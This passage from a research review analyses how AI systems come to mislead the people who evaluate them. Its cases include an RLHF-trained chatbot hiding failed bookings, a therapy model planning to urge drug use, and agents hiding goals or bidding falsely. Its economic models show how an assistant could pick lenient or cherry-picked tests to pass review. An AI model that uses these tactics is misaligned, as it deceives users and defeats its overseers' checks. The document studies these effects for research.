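These results have several possible explanations. A system might predict what the evaluator will believe and choose its words to change that belief. Training might instead reinforce whatever raises approval, without the system representing anyone's beliefs. Or people might prefer agreeable text, in which case the system can please them without misleading them.

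People's liking for agreement explains much of what happened in the therapy setting and probably much of the GPT-4o episode. A gambler who wants encouragement and gets it isn't mistaken about what the chatbot said. But this can't explain the booking setting, where users gave good ratings because they didn't know that the booking had failed. It also poorly explains how evaluators judged the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, because a program can't flatter anyone and the evaluators were trying to find out whether it worked. They earned 9 dollars for a correct judgement made with full confidence and 1 dollar for a wrong one.

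The same programs show that a system can learn to mislead people without predicting their beliefs. No evaluator took part in that training, and the reward depended only on two simple tests. Programs that passed simple tests but failed hard ones were rewarded, and they later misled people who also wrote simple tests. In the favourite-colour experiment, a user's liking for red was likewise enough for the chatbot to learn which replies would earn a good rating, even though it gave the chatbot no information about how his mind works.

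Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. This is weak evidence that the RLHF model didn't represent its programs as deceptive, since the method might have failed for some other reason.

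Liang and colleagues' index rules out mere confusion as the reason the shopping assistant claimed the feature, but it doesn't show whether the assistant was trying to influence the customer's belief or had only learned that such claims earn good ratings. In either case, the assistant would claim the feature whether or not the product had it.

The best evidence that a system aims to influence beliefs comes from the therapy chatbot's reasoning. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write private notes before replying. When a user was trying to quit methamphetamine, the model planned to tell him that a small hit was exactly what he needed, partly because validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. But the prompt had pressed the model to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted, and it usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The model had not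 written such notes during training, so it may have been making up reasons for behavior it had already learned.

Some of the learned behaviour also carried over to new situations. A chatbot that had learned to encourage risky choices by leaving out their drawbacks also lied about failed bookings, although it had never been trained on bookings. It had therefore learned more than a set of phrases, though perhaps only a general habit of withholding bad news.

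The definition in *AI Deception* doesn't depend on intent, so the shopping assistant can meet it whether it aims to influence customers' beliefs or only follows a habit. The difference matters for predicting how a system will behave with an evaluator unlike those in its training. A habit may fail with an evaluator who checks different things, whereas a system that aims to influence beliefs can look for a new way to mislead her.

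One could test this by telling the trained shopping assistant, for the first time, that its customer can see the product's full specification. If it stops claiming that the product has the missing feature without further training, it is probably taking account of what the customer knows, whereas if it continues, it is probably following a habit.

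## How those being influenced respond

A customer who suspects that a shopping assistant praises every product can discount its praise, and a reviewer who knows that a system is optimized for her approval can expect its work to look better than it is. People can also take advantage of an agent that cares about their beliefs. A taxi driver who knows that his passenger is guilt-averse might get a larger tip by saying he expects one.

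### An evaluator who sees it coming

In Holmström's model of career concerns, managers work hard to impress future employers, and the employers know it. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same. The model applies just as well to a reviewer who judges an assistant's ability from a piece of its work:

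result = ability + effort + noise

She sees only the result. Effort is anything the assistant does to make this result better than its ability alone would make it, and noise is luck. Before she sees the result, she estimates the ability at m. She expects an effort of e, so she subtracts e from the result and then moves her estimate part of the way towards what is left:

new estimate = m + w · (result − e − m)

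The weight w is larger if results are a precise sign of ability, and smaller if she already knew the ability precisely. If the results and her prior knowledge are equally precise, w is 1/2.

The assistant's payoff is her new estimate minus a penalty of a²/2, where a is its effort. Raising effort increases her estimate at a rate of 1/2 and the penalty at a rate of a, so the payoff is highest at a = 1/2, where the penalty is 1/8. The effort she expects doesn't affect this choice, because it lowers her estimate by the same amount whatever the assistant does.

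A reviewer who understands all this expects an effort of 1/2 and subtracts it. Her estimate is then right on average, and the assistant has spent 1/8 without improving her opinion. It still can't afford to stop, as its average payoffs show:

| | Assistant makes no effort | Assistant makes an effort of 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer expects no effort | m | m + 1/8 |
| Reviewer expects an effort of 1/2 | m − 1/4 | m − 1/8 |

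The assistant does better by making the effort in both rows. It would be better off in the top left cell than in the bottom right one, but it can't convince her that it won't try to impress her. Economists call this signal jamming.

If the reviewer never subtracted anything, the assistant would make the same effort, and her estimate would be 1/4 too high. Warning reviewers about flattering work therefore makes their estimates more accurate but doesn't reduce the assistant's incentive to flatter. For the same reason, a system's attempts to impress people are poor evidence that those people are fooled.

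The effort is wasted if it doesn't improve the work. In Holmström's model, the manager's effort improves output, so the employer benefits. An assistant that spends its effort checking its code gives the reviewer half a unit of better work at a cost of 1/8, but nobody gains if it spends that effort on confident wording.

The incentive fades as the reviewer learns the assistant's ability. If that ability never changes and each result is as precise as her first guess was, she gives the first result a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11. An assistant that cares only about her opinion after the next result puts an effort of 1/11 into the tenth. But the ability of a new version is unknown, so the incentive returns to full strength with each release.

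The reviewer's estimates are right on average only because she knows how much effort to subtract. But assistants may differ in how easily they can impress her. If an effort of a lowers one assistant's payoff by a²/4, it makes an effort of 1. Another might be honest and make none. If she subtracts the average effort, 1/2, from both, she will estimate the first at 1/4 above its ability and the second at 1/4 below. These errors average to zero, but she will rank the first assistant above the honest one even when they are equally able.

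### What a pass mark allows

An agent can't shift a rational observer's average belief by choosing what evidence to produce, because evidence that would raise her belief if it came out one way must lower it if it came out the other. The agent can still benefit if the observer acts only when her belief reaches a certain level.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The same numbers could apply to a coding assistant whose work is good 30% of the time and a reviewer who passes any work she thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. The assistant chooses a test, and the reviewer sees both the test and its result.

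| Test the assistant chooses | Work she passes | Decisions she gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 0% | 70% |
| One that only good work passes | 30% | 100% |
| One that all good work and 3/7 of bad work passes | 60% | 70% |

The lenient test is the best one for the assistant. It passes all the good work, which is 30% of the total, and 3/7 of the bad work, which is 70% of the total, so another 30% passes. Work that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be good, and the reviewer accepts it. Work that fails is certainly bad. On average, she believes the work has a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 chance of being good, the same as before the test.

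So she approves twice as much work as she knows to be good, even though her reasoning is sound. The test doesn't help her either, since she would have been right just as often by rejecting everything unseen.

This works because her decision jumps from no to yes at the pass mark. If the assistant's score were the probability she gives to the work being good, it would average 0.3 whatever the test. The assistant in Holmström's model gains nothing on average for the same reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the sender does best to reveal everything if the reward rises faster and faster with the observer's belief, and nothing if it rises more and more slowly. A score equal to the square of her belief is an example of the first case, and would average 0.3 with the strict test, 0.15 with the lenient one and 0.09 with none.

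A stricter reviewer gets better tests. If she could commit to passing only work that is at least 75% likely to be good, the assistant would have to choose a test that lets through a third as much bad work. She would then pass 40% of the work and get 90% of her decisions right. This commitment is hard to keep, because if the assistant used the lenient test anyway, she would lose nothing by passing work that was 50% likely to be good. A strict threshold could also lead her to reject good work if no test is precise enough to meet it.

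Aiming exactly at the pass mark is risky for the assistant too. If the reviewer thinks that only 25% of its work is good, she will put the chance that work passing the lenient test is good at 44%, and reject everything. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor with a similar problem. The experienced judge knows how many defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. Such a prosecutor or assistant has a reason to leave a margin for error, which makes its evidence more informative.

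### Hurried people and reward models

The prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Kamenica (2019) points out, the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much he will learn in private and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. For an assistant, the more important assumptions are that the observer sees which test the assistant chose, knows how often the work is good, and reasons correctly from both.

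A hurried reviewer may read that the tests passed without checking what they tested. If she assumes that only good work could pass them, the assistant can choose tests that any work would pass, and she will approve all of its work instead of 60%.

The assistant can also run several tests and report only one that passed. If bad work has a 3/7 chance of passing each test independently, it has an 81% chance of passing at least one of three. A reviewer who thinks only one test was run would approve 87% of the work, and only about a third of what she approved would be good. If she knew about the other two tests, she would approve none of the work.

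The reviewer's starting belief may also be wrong. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, describes a politician who designs a policy experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder. If they start with the same belief, and the bureaucrat's effort rises more and more slowly with his expectations, no experiment helps the politician. When starting beliefs differ, the limit on average beliefs protects the reviewer less. For instance, if she thinks that 60% of the assistant's work is good when only 30% is, she will pass everything if she sees no tests, so the assistant gains most by showing her none. If she instead underestimates the assistant, it has an incentive to show her a thorough test.

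The evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF didn't know which answers came from the RLHF-trained model, so they couldn't have known how much to discount them.

A reward model violates these assumptions in another way. It learns from the outputs in its training data how much to discount an impressive answer. In Holmström's terms, if those outputs contained no effort to impress, the reward model subtracts nothing. The system it trains then learns to make an effort of 1/2, and the reward model overestimates the system by 1/4. The developer can collect new judgements and retrain the reward model to subtract 1/2. This would correct the average error but not remove the incentive.

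A reward model's average score need not match the average quality of the outputs it scores. A rational reviewer who saw every piece of work pass would conclude that the test was worthless, but a reward model whose parameters stay fixed during training can give every output a high score indefinitely. This is an inference from how developers use reward models, not an experimental result.

In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, an economist suggests using Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to think about the dangers of persuasive AI. One commenter doubts that anyone could define the model's set of possible states of the world in most real cases. The set is easier to define for code that either works or doesn't than for a long conversation about somebody's politics or health.

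### Making a guilt-averse person feel worse

A person who knows that someone else is guilt-averse can try to make that person feel guiltier. Cardella (2015), in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, cites psychologists who found that people do this by conveying how much they will suffer if they don't get their way. An editor told Cardella that some assistant professors mention their upcoming tenure review when they submit a paper to a journal.

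Cardella tested this with 222 pairs of students at the University of Arizona. In the main game, the first mover could end the game at once, which gave him 6 dollars and the second mover 2, or trust the second mover to choose between two options:

- The kind option gave the first mover 10 dollars and the second mover 4.
- The selfish option gave the second mover 6 dollars. The first mover got either nothing or 6 dollars, with equal probability.

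After a first mover chose to trust, he had an 80% chance of learning which of the two amounts he would get from the selfish option. If he learned it, he could tell the second mover or keep quiet, but he couldn't lie. Because some first movers never learned the amount, a second mover who heard nothing couldn't be sure that the first mover was hiding anything.

Guilt aversion implies that first movers should reveal their payoff from the second mover's selfish option if it is 0 dollars and hide it if it is 6. For example, if the second mover thinks the first mover was expecting 7 dollars, the selfish option lets the first mover down by 7 dollars if he gets nothing and by only 1 dollar if he gets 6.

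The main game had 111 pairs. Another 66 pairs played a version in which the first mover had no choice about whether to trust, and 45 played one in which he could reveal nothing. In the two versions that allowed disclosure, 124 second movers made a choice:

| What the first mover revealed | Second movers who chose the kind option | First mover's average payoff at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That he would get 0 | 12 of 30 (40%) | $4.00 |
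| Nothing | 7 of 61 (11%) | $1.15 if the amount was 0, $6.46 if it was 6 |
| That he would get 6 | 2 of 33 (6%) | $6.24 |

Revealing a zero was therefore worth almost 3 dollars to a first mover, while hiding a six was worth only about 20 cents. Yet first movers revealed 30 of 43 zeros and 33 of 55 sixes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Cardella suggests that some first movers didn't realise how much guilt they could cause. In a questionnaire after the game, those who had revealed a zero thought that doing so would make a selfish choice feel worse, while those who had hidden one mostly thought it would make no difference. Others may have felt guilty about making someone feel guilty, or hoped to be treated more kindly for showing honesty.

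The second movers' choices have explanations other than guilt. When the selfish option leaves the first mover with nothing, the kind option gives him 10 dollars more and costs the second mover 2. When the selfish option leaves him with 6, the kind one gives him only 4 more for the same cost. A second mover who wanted to raise the total, or to help whoever had least, would therefore respond to a zero just as a guilt-averse one would. Cardella admits that he can't separate these motives. He doubts that they are easy to separate, since telling somebody how badly you will do also tells them how much good they can do. He could largely rule out gratitude for the first mover's trust, because second movers behaved much the same when the first mover had no choice. The second movers also said that they would feel guiltier about a selfish choice if they knew it left the first mover with nothing.

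In the guilt formula, a first mover can increase the shortfall by revealing a true payoff of zero, which lowers what the second mover thinks he will get, or by exaggerating his hopes, which would raise what she thinks he expected. Cardella tested only the first. Staying quiet about a payoff of six is closer to manipulation than revealing a zero, which gives the second mover relevant information.

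The tactic also did not work well enough to make trusting profitable. At the rates in the table, a first mover who always revealed a zero and always hid a six would have averaged about 4.90 dollars from trusting, less than the 6 dollars he could have had for certain. First movers did trust more often when they could reveal something, 52% of the time compared with 38% when they could not. Cardella calls this difference marginally significant and acknowledges that they may simply have liked having more information or control.

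### Expecting too much

A recipient could exploit guilt directly by claiming to expect more than he does. If the giver followed the guilt formula with θ above 1, the recipient could get everything the giver has, but real people give in less than the formula predicts.

Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017), in *The limits of guilt*, gave 108 students in Innsbruck 16 euros each to divide with another student. Before learning what the recipient expected, each giver filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible expectation from 0 to 16 euros. The recipient's actual expectation then determined which entry was paid out. The table shows how the same person responds to different expectations, so any link between expectations and giving can't come from givers assuming that others think like them.

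Average gifts rose with the recipient's expectation, peaked at 3.75 euros when he expected an equal split, and then fell. A recipient who could choose what to report would therefore do best to name 8 of the 16 euros.

The average conceals very different responses:

| How the gift changed as the recipient expected more | Dictators |
| --- | --- |
| Always nothing, with at most one exception | 15 |
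| The same positive amount throughout | 7 |
| Rose | 19 |
| Fell | 22 |
| Rose, then fell | 22 |
| No clear pattern | 23 |

Of the 22 dictators whose gifts rose and then fell as recipients expected more, half began giving less when the recipient expected an equal split or within a euro of it, and the rest began at lower expectations. The wish to surprise people can explain why some dictators gave less to those who expected more, but not why the same dictator's gifts would first rise and then fall. Balafoutas and Fornwagner think these dictators were punishing recipients for asking too much, though they say they can't be sure.

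The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The correlation between gifts and expectations was 0.13 up to the equal split and only −0.06 beyond it, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in money was also small, since average gifts never fell below 2.50 euros. Ellingsen and colleagues' Swedish data show a similar pattern. The average gift was 28% of the money when the recipient expected between 20% and 40% of it, and about 21% when the recipient expected more than that, though the second group had only 24 pairs.

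The dictators in Innsbruck also took the recipients' guesses to be sincere. A dictator who suspected the recipient of exaggerating might react more harshly or just ignore him. Balafoutas and Fornwagner cite an experiment by Andreoni and Rao in which recipients could communicate with dictators and very large requests could be counterproductive. That experiment comes closer to testing deliberate exaggeration, though a request isn't quite a claim about what one expects.

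Other experiments also show that expectations lose their influence when they are too high. According to *Facing expectations*, many people are willing to fulfil a partner's expectation as long as it expresses a reasonable hope. In *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021) showed dictators both what their recipient expected and what other dictators had given on average. Dictators used a low expectation as an excuse to give less, largely ignored a high one, and gave less when it was very high.

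This asymmetry suggests that a guilt-averse person gains more easily from someone's low expectations than others gain from claiming high ones. A passenger who persuades her driver to expect a small tip will probably leave a small one, but a driver who claims to expect all the money in her wallet probably won't get a larger tip by doing so.

The driver might do better to tell passengers what others tip. Danilov and colleagues found that information about what others gave had a stronger effect than the recipient's expectation. They also show that people can infer either one from the other. A passenger who doesn't know the local custom may take the driver's expectation as a sign of it, and so tip more even if she doesn't mind letting him down. A false claim that everyone tips 20% could therefore raise tips even from people who feel no guilt.

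### Taking people at their word

Economists who study guilt have to guard against exaggeration in their own experiments. Ellingsen and colleagues warn that recipients who think dictators are guilt-averse should inflate their reported beliefs, perhaps heavily. A prize for the best guess wouldn't prevent this, since a small chance of 100 kronor is worth less than a much larger gift. The researchers therefore didn't tell recipients who would see their guesses, and they told the dictators this, so the dictators had no reason to suspect exaggeration.

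Balafoutas and Fornwagner used the same approach but point out its weaknesses. Some recipients might guess what their answers are for, and dictators who learn that the experimenters have kept something from the recipients may wonder what else the experimenters are hiding.

An AI agent with many users would have even more trouble keeping such a secret. These experiments only involved people dealing with other people, so we can only infer how users would treat a guilt-averse agent, but the objective gives them a clear reason to exaggerate their expectations. If the agent takes stated expectations at face value and θ is above 1, it will provide whatever a user says she expects, as far as it can. It won't treat any expectation as excessive unless the designer adds a limit.

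A user who exaggerates her expectations may leave other users worse off. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two people and tries to minimize the larger disappointment. Both expect 5 hours, but one says she expects 9. The agent gives her 7 hours and the honest user 3, because each then appears to be 2 hours short. If both learn to say 10, they get 5 hours each, and the agent no longer learns anything from asking.

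A designer could copy the dictators in Innsbruck and have the agent disregard any expectation above an equal share. With a cap of 5 hours, the user who says 9 gets only 5. The cap limits exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive for it, since a user who expects 2 hours can still say 5. It would also give too little to a user with a good reason to expect more than an equal share, such as one the agent had promised 7 hours.

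The agent could instead subtract the exaggeration it expects, as Holmström's evaluator subtracts effort. If users typically add 3 hours, it would take 3 hours off every claim. Users would still have to exaggerate to avoid losing out, because the agent would treat a user who truthfully said 5 hours as expecting only 2.

Fixing the reference belief early stops an agent from lowering expectations later, but it doesn't stop users from exaggerating and only gives them a reason to do so sooner.

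Actions are harder to fake than statements if they require giving something up. When Ann gave up a sure dollar to trust Bob, he had good reason to think that she expected him to share. ToMAGA estimates its partner's expectation from moves alone, so talking wouldn't change its estimate. Similarly, an assistant could give more weight to a meeting that a user has booked for Friday to present its report than to her statement that she expects the report by then. But a user who knows that the assistant watches her calendar can book a meeting she doesn't need and cancel it with little trouble.

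## Signalling by agents trained on other agents' beliefs

Artificial agents can learn to influence each other's beliefs through actions rather than statements, just as a user can influence an assistant's beliefs by booking a meeting she doesn't need. Researchers can study this by adding a term for one agent's beliefs to another agent's reward and varying the size of that term. Some agents trained this way learned to hide information or mislead others. But so did some agents whose rewards didn't depend on others' beliefs, so it's hard to tell how much the belief term contributes to this behavior.

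### Revealing or hiding a goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals pays. A second agent, Bob, has to work this out by watching her. Alice's objective is

her own reward + β · information about the goal

The information term measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from the agent's moves. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal.

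Suppose the two goals are equally likely. If Alice goes left for the left goal and right for the right one, a single move reveals the goal, and the term equals 1 bit. If she goes up in both cases, it equals zero. If she goes right for the left goal and left for the right one, it equals 1 bit again, because Bob could learn that she starts away from the goal. A negative β therefore rewards her for leaving Bob ignorant, not for convincing him of something false.

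The first test used a grid of 25 squares with a goal in each top corner. With β at 0.025, Alice's first move usually revealed her goal. With β at −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which did not lengthen her route. Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's behaviour and trained Bob to reach the goal. He took about 30% longer when Alice hid the goal than when she revealed it. With β at zero, his results were in between, but closer to those with the Alice who revealed the goal.

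The researchers trained ten Bobs with each Alice and reported the best one, so Bob had ample opportunity to adapt. But he can't recover information that Alice never gave him, whereas a reviewer who knows that an assistant is trying to impress her can subtract the effect of the effort she expects from the performance she sees.

Alice also learned to take a longer route to hide the goal from Bob. In a second game, each agent needed a key to open a door. Alice could pick up a key that opened only the correct door, which revealed the goal, or make a detour to a master key. With β at zero or 0.25, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her nearly every time. With β at −0.25, she took it about half the time, and Bob beat or tied with her in far fewer than half of the games.

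Alice trained alone, so she learned to control the evidence available to any observer, not the beliefs of a particular observer. Strouse and colleagues measured how quickly Bob reached the goal, but not how wrong his beliefs were along the way.

### Robbers and cops

A reward can also depend on what one particular observer believes. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, describe a robber who wants to reach one of three banks while the cops try to guess which one. At each time step, the robber gets

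- 10 if he is at his bank and the cops believe he wants another one,
- −10 if he is at his bank and the cops have guessed correctly,
- 0 if he is anywhere else.

In the main example, the cops keep their current guess with at least 90% probability at each step. Otherwise, they switch to a bank that the robber has just moved closer to or is standing in.

If the robber goes straight to his bank and stays there, the cops have a 10% chance at each step of working out which bank is his. If they start out wrong, he collects 10 a step for about ten steps. He loses 10 at every step after that, so his long-run average approaches −10. Ornik and Topcu calculated the best policy instead of training an agent to find it. The robber stays until the cops work out which bank is his, heads for another bank until they change their minds, and then comes back, averaging about 3.9 a step.

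The gap between 3.9 and −10 exaggerates the value of deception, because a robber who stayed away from his bank would average zero. But the feints did help him, since his reward fell substantially when Ornik and Topcu barred him from entering the other two banks. Barring him from only one of them made almost no difference, because he could still pretend to want the other.

The robber doesn't need to know exactly how the cops think either. A robber who knew only that the cops' chance of reconsidering was between 5% and 20% averaged about 3.5. One who couldn't observe the cops' current guess did worse, but still much better than one who went straight to his bank and stayed.

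The reward depends on the cops' belief because that belief determines whether they set a trap. If the model included the trap as an event, the reward could depend on outcomes alone, and the robber would have the same reason to feint. The guilt-averse traveller, by contrast, cares what the driver expects even though he can't do anything about it.

### Rewards for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for knowing what others believe, whether or not those beliefs are true:

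task reward − λ · average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs

Here λ sets how much prediction matters. An agent can reduce its prediction error by observing others more closely, or by acting in ways that make their beliefs easier to predict.

During training, each agent's network produces explicit beliefs, which the researchers compare with the other agents' predictions. They train the part of the network that produces these beliefs only on the true facts, so an agent can't learn to make the others' predictions wrong by producing false beliefs. An assistant that has to ask people what they expect has no such protection against people exaggerating their answers.

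In the experiment, a team tried to stay close to one of two landmarks while keeping an adversary away from it. The team members received clues about which landmark was the target, but the adversary had to infer it from their movements. The table shows average rewards over five training runs. In all three versions, every agent also learned to form its own beliefs.

| Who was rewarded for predicting beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
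| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it was the one rewarded for prediction. In some games, members of the rewarded team swapped landmarks, which might have confused the adversary. But the team could also have won by understanding the adversary better, without misleading it. Oguntola and colleagues report only the rewards, not how often the adversary was wrong about the target, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They call the results preliminary because they tested only one simple environment.

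By itself, this reward doesn't favour honesty or deception. An agent that has convinced another that the left landmark is the target can predict that belief equally well whether the belief is true or false.

### Misleading others for ordinary payoffs

A poker player who cares only about money still gains from a bluff, because her opponent acts on what he believes. In a causal diagram, the path runs from her bet to his belief, then to his decision, and then to her winnings. An agent can therefore have an incentive to control another agent's belief even when its reward doesn't directly depend on that belief.

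Robots evolved to exploit this in a 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues, in which teams that could signal with lights competed for food. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robots spontaneously developed signals that misled their competitors and so reduced competition for the food. Selection favoured robots that gathered food well and did not directly reward them for their rivals' mistakes. In a 2009 follow-up, Mitri and colleagues reported that robots suppressed information, which is more like Alice hiding her goal than lying about it.

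Language models also mislead each other when only outcomes count. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put groups of five agents through six games, each lasting ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do and then chose its action. Announcements cost nothing and bound nobody. In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

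| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, weakest link | 96.7%, diner's dilemma |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, tragedy of the commons | 98.6%, El Farol bar |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, weakest link | 61.9%, volunteer's dilemma |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, so an agent has little to gain by promising more than it will do. In the diner's dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Each agent gets a reward of 3 if they all order cheap meals and 2 if they all order expensive ones. In the bar game, agents enjoy going to the bar only if fewer than half of them go. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice.

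Most of the broken announcements were planned. In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where this was true of only 4.5%. Shi and colleagues note that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

The rate at which agents broke their announcements also changed as they played. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, before it had seen any results, but only 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

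A broken announcement misleads only people who believed it, so under the definition in *AI Deception*, one that fools nobody isn't deceptive. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents rated their trust in each other between 1.0 and 1.2 out of 5, so their broken announcements probably fooled hardly anyone. They all ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often but earned 2.99, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

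Announcements mattered more when Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies. Some models treated the announcements as commitments, while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The client's belief has a clearer role in the bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their claims with the profiles. The study used 50 scenarios and six bidding models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

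In single-round bidding with no instructions about deception, bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, and averaged three to four false claims per session. Telling bidders they could deceive raised these figures slightly but barely improved their chances of winning, which stayed at or below 12% for every model.

Ying and colleagues then let the agents review a bidding session and rewrite their own instructions. When deception was allowed, Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after one revision and made more false claims. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition favours deception and that deceptive strategies carry over to new tasks better than honest ones.

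Qwen's win rate improved by a large margin, but false claims may not have caused the improvement, since the revised instructions may also have made its bids clearer or more relevant. Qwen already made a false claim in 94% of sessions before the revision, so competition didn't create the habit of lying. The client was always GPT-4o, so the agents may have found tactics that persuade that model but might not work on a human client.

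Agents that are supposed to cooperate can have the same incentive. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which one agent has information that the agents after it need. That agent can raise its own payoff by omitting, distorting or inventing details in its report, which the others then act on. Across their simulations of agents exploiting incentives, Huang and colleagues find that warnings in the prompt are often not enough to stop exploitation if it still benefits the agent and nothing in the environment prevents it.

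An informed agent may have a reason to distort figures only slightly. Suppose it gains 1 point for every unit it adds to a figure, but each unit also adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the others notice. If they notice, it gains nothing. Its expected gain from adding x units is x · (1 − 0.05x), which is highest at 10 units. If the others check twice as carefully, so that each unit adds 10 percentage points, the agent does best to add 5 units, so it lies less but still has a reason to lie.

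### Measuring what a belief term adds

None of these robots or language models had a belief term in its reward. Their behaviour shows that ordinary payoffs can be enough to produce misleading signals, but not whether a belief-dependent reward would produce more of them. Researchers could test this by training the same agents in the same game with and without the belief term, then measuring how wrong the other agents' beliefs are and what each agent receives.

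An experiment needs to measure both the contracts won and the client's error. Suppose a bidder is rewarded for how much the client overestimates its abilities. If the client becomes more mistaken but the bidder wins no more contracts, the belief term has created deception that the game itself didn't reward. If the bidder also wins more contracts, the term might only have helped it find a strategy that the game already rewarded.

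*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) comes close to this experiment. It trained agents to play a hidden-role game as soldiers on a grid. Four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier has to find and shoot him, and a green soldier only harvests trees. Blue soldiers can't see which team the others belong to, and dragging the general takes at least two of them, so they have to work out whom to trust.

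In four of the eight training runs, the red soldier received a bonus for making others doubt that it was red. For each action, the soldier estimated the factor ρ by which an observer would multiply the probability that it was red. The bonus was proportional to −log ρ, so it was positive if the action made the soldier seem less likely to be red.

Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that another soldier is red. If a red soldier would take a certain action 50% of the time and other soldiers would take it 10% of the time, then ρ is 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8. The probability rises to 56%, and the red soldier receives a penalty. If instead a red soldier would take the action 10% of the time and other soldiers 30%, ρ is about 0.38. The probability falls to 8%, and the red soldier receives a bonus.

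Like ToMAGA's guilt penalty, this bonus depends on the agent's estimate of what another agent believes. But Aitchison and colleagues trained the estimates to match the other agents' actual predictions, which makes it harder for an agent to increase its bonus through a mistaken estimate. Both groups had the same network for predicting beliefs, so the bonus was the only planned difference between them.

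| | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that blue soldiers gave to others' true roles | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Red soldier's score (10 for a win, −10 for a loss) | −7.21 ± 0.58 | −8.71 ± 0.04 |

The belief term seems to have made blue soldiers more mistaken and helped the red soldier a little. The evidence for the first effect is weaker than it looks, because each group had only four runs and the 95% intervals overlap. Aitchison and colleagues say the deceived blue soldiers did worse than the 0.659 they would have scored by guessing from the number of soldiers on each team, but that figure lies inside both intervals. The difference in game scores is clearer, though it appeared only at the end of training, and the red soldier still lost most of its games.

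Without the bonus, the red soldier did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful than they had expected or hard to learn. The red soldier scored higher with the bonus, so deceiving blue appears to have helped even under the ordinary rules. This favours the second explanation, in which the bonus helped the agent discover a useful strategy. The researchers chose a bonus that made up only about a quarter of the red soldier's reward, and they ask whether a larger one would lead it to deceive at the expense of winning.

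The green soldier also learned to disguise its role, although it received no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that it did so to avoid being shot, because the red soldier was pretending to be green. An experimenter who recorded only red's behaviour and blue's beliefs would miss green's disguise.

The same comparison is possible with language models if the experimenter can measure what a listener believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking a language model for the listener's beliefs after each turn and comparing them with the facts. For example, if a house has no garage and the buyer's probability that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, her error on that point rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the other measures tested, including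 one that counted false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward for keeping the listener's beliefs accurate. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. This is promising, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of the belief term. That would also require training the same model on the task reward alone.

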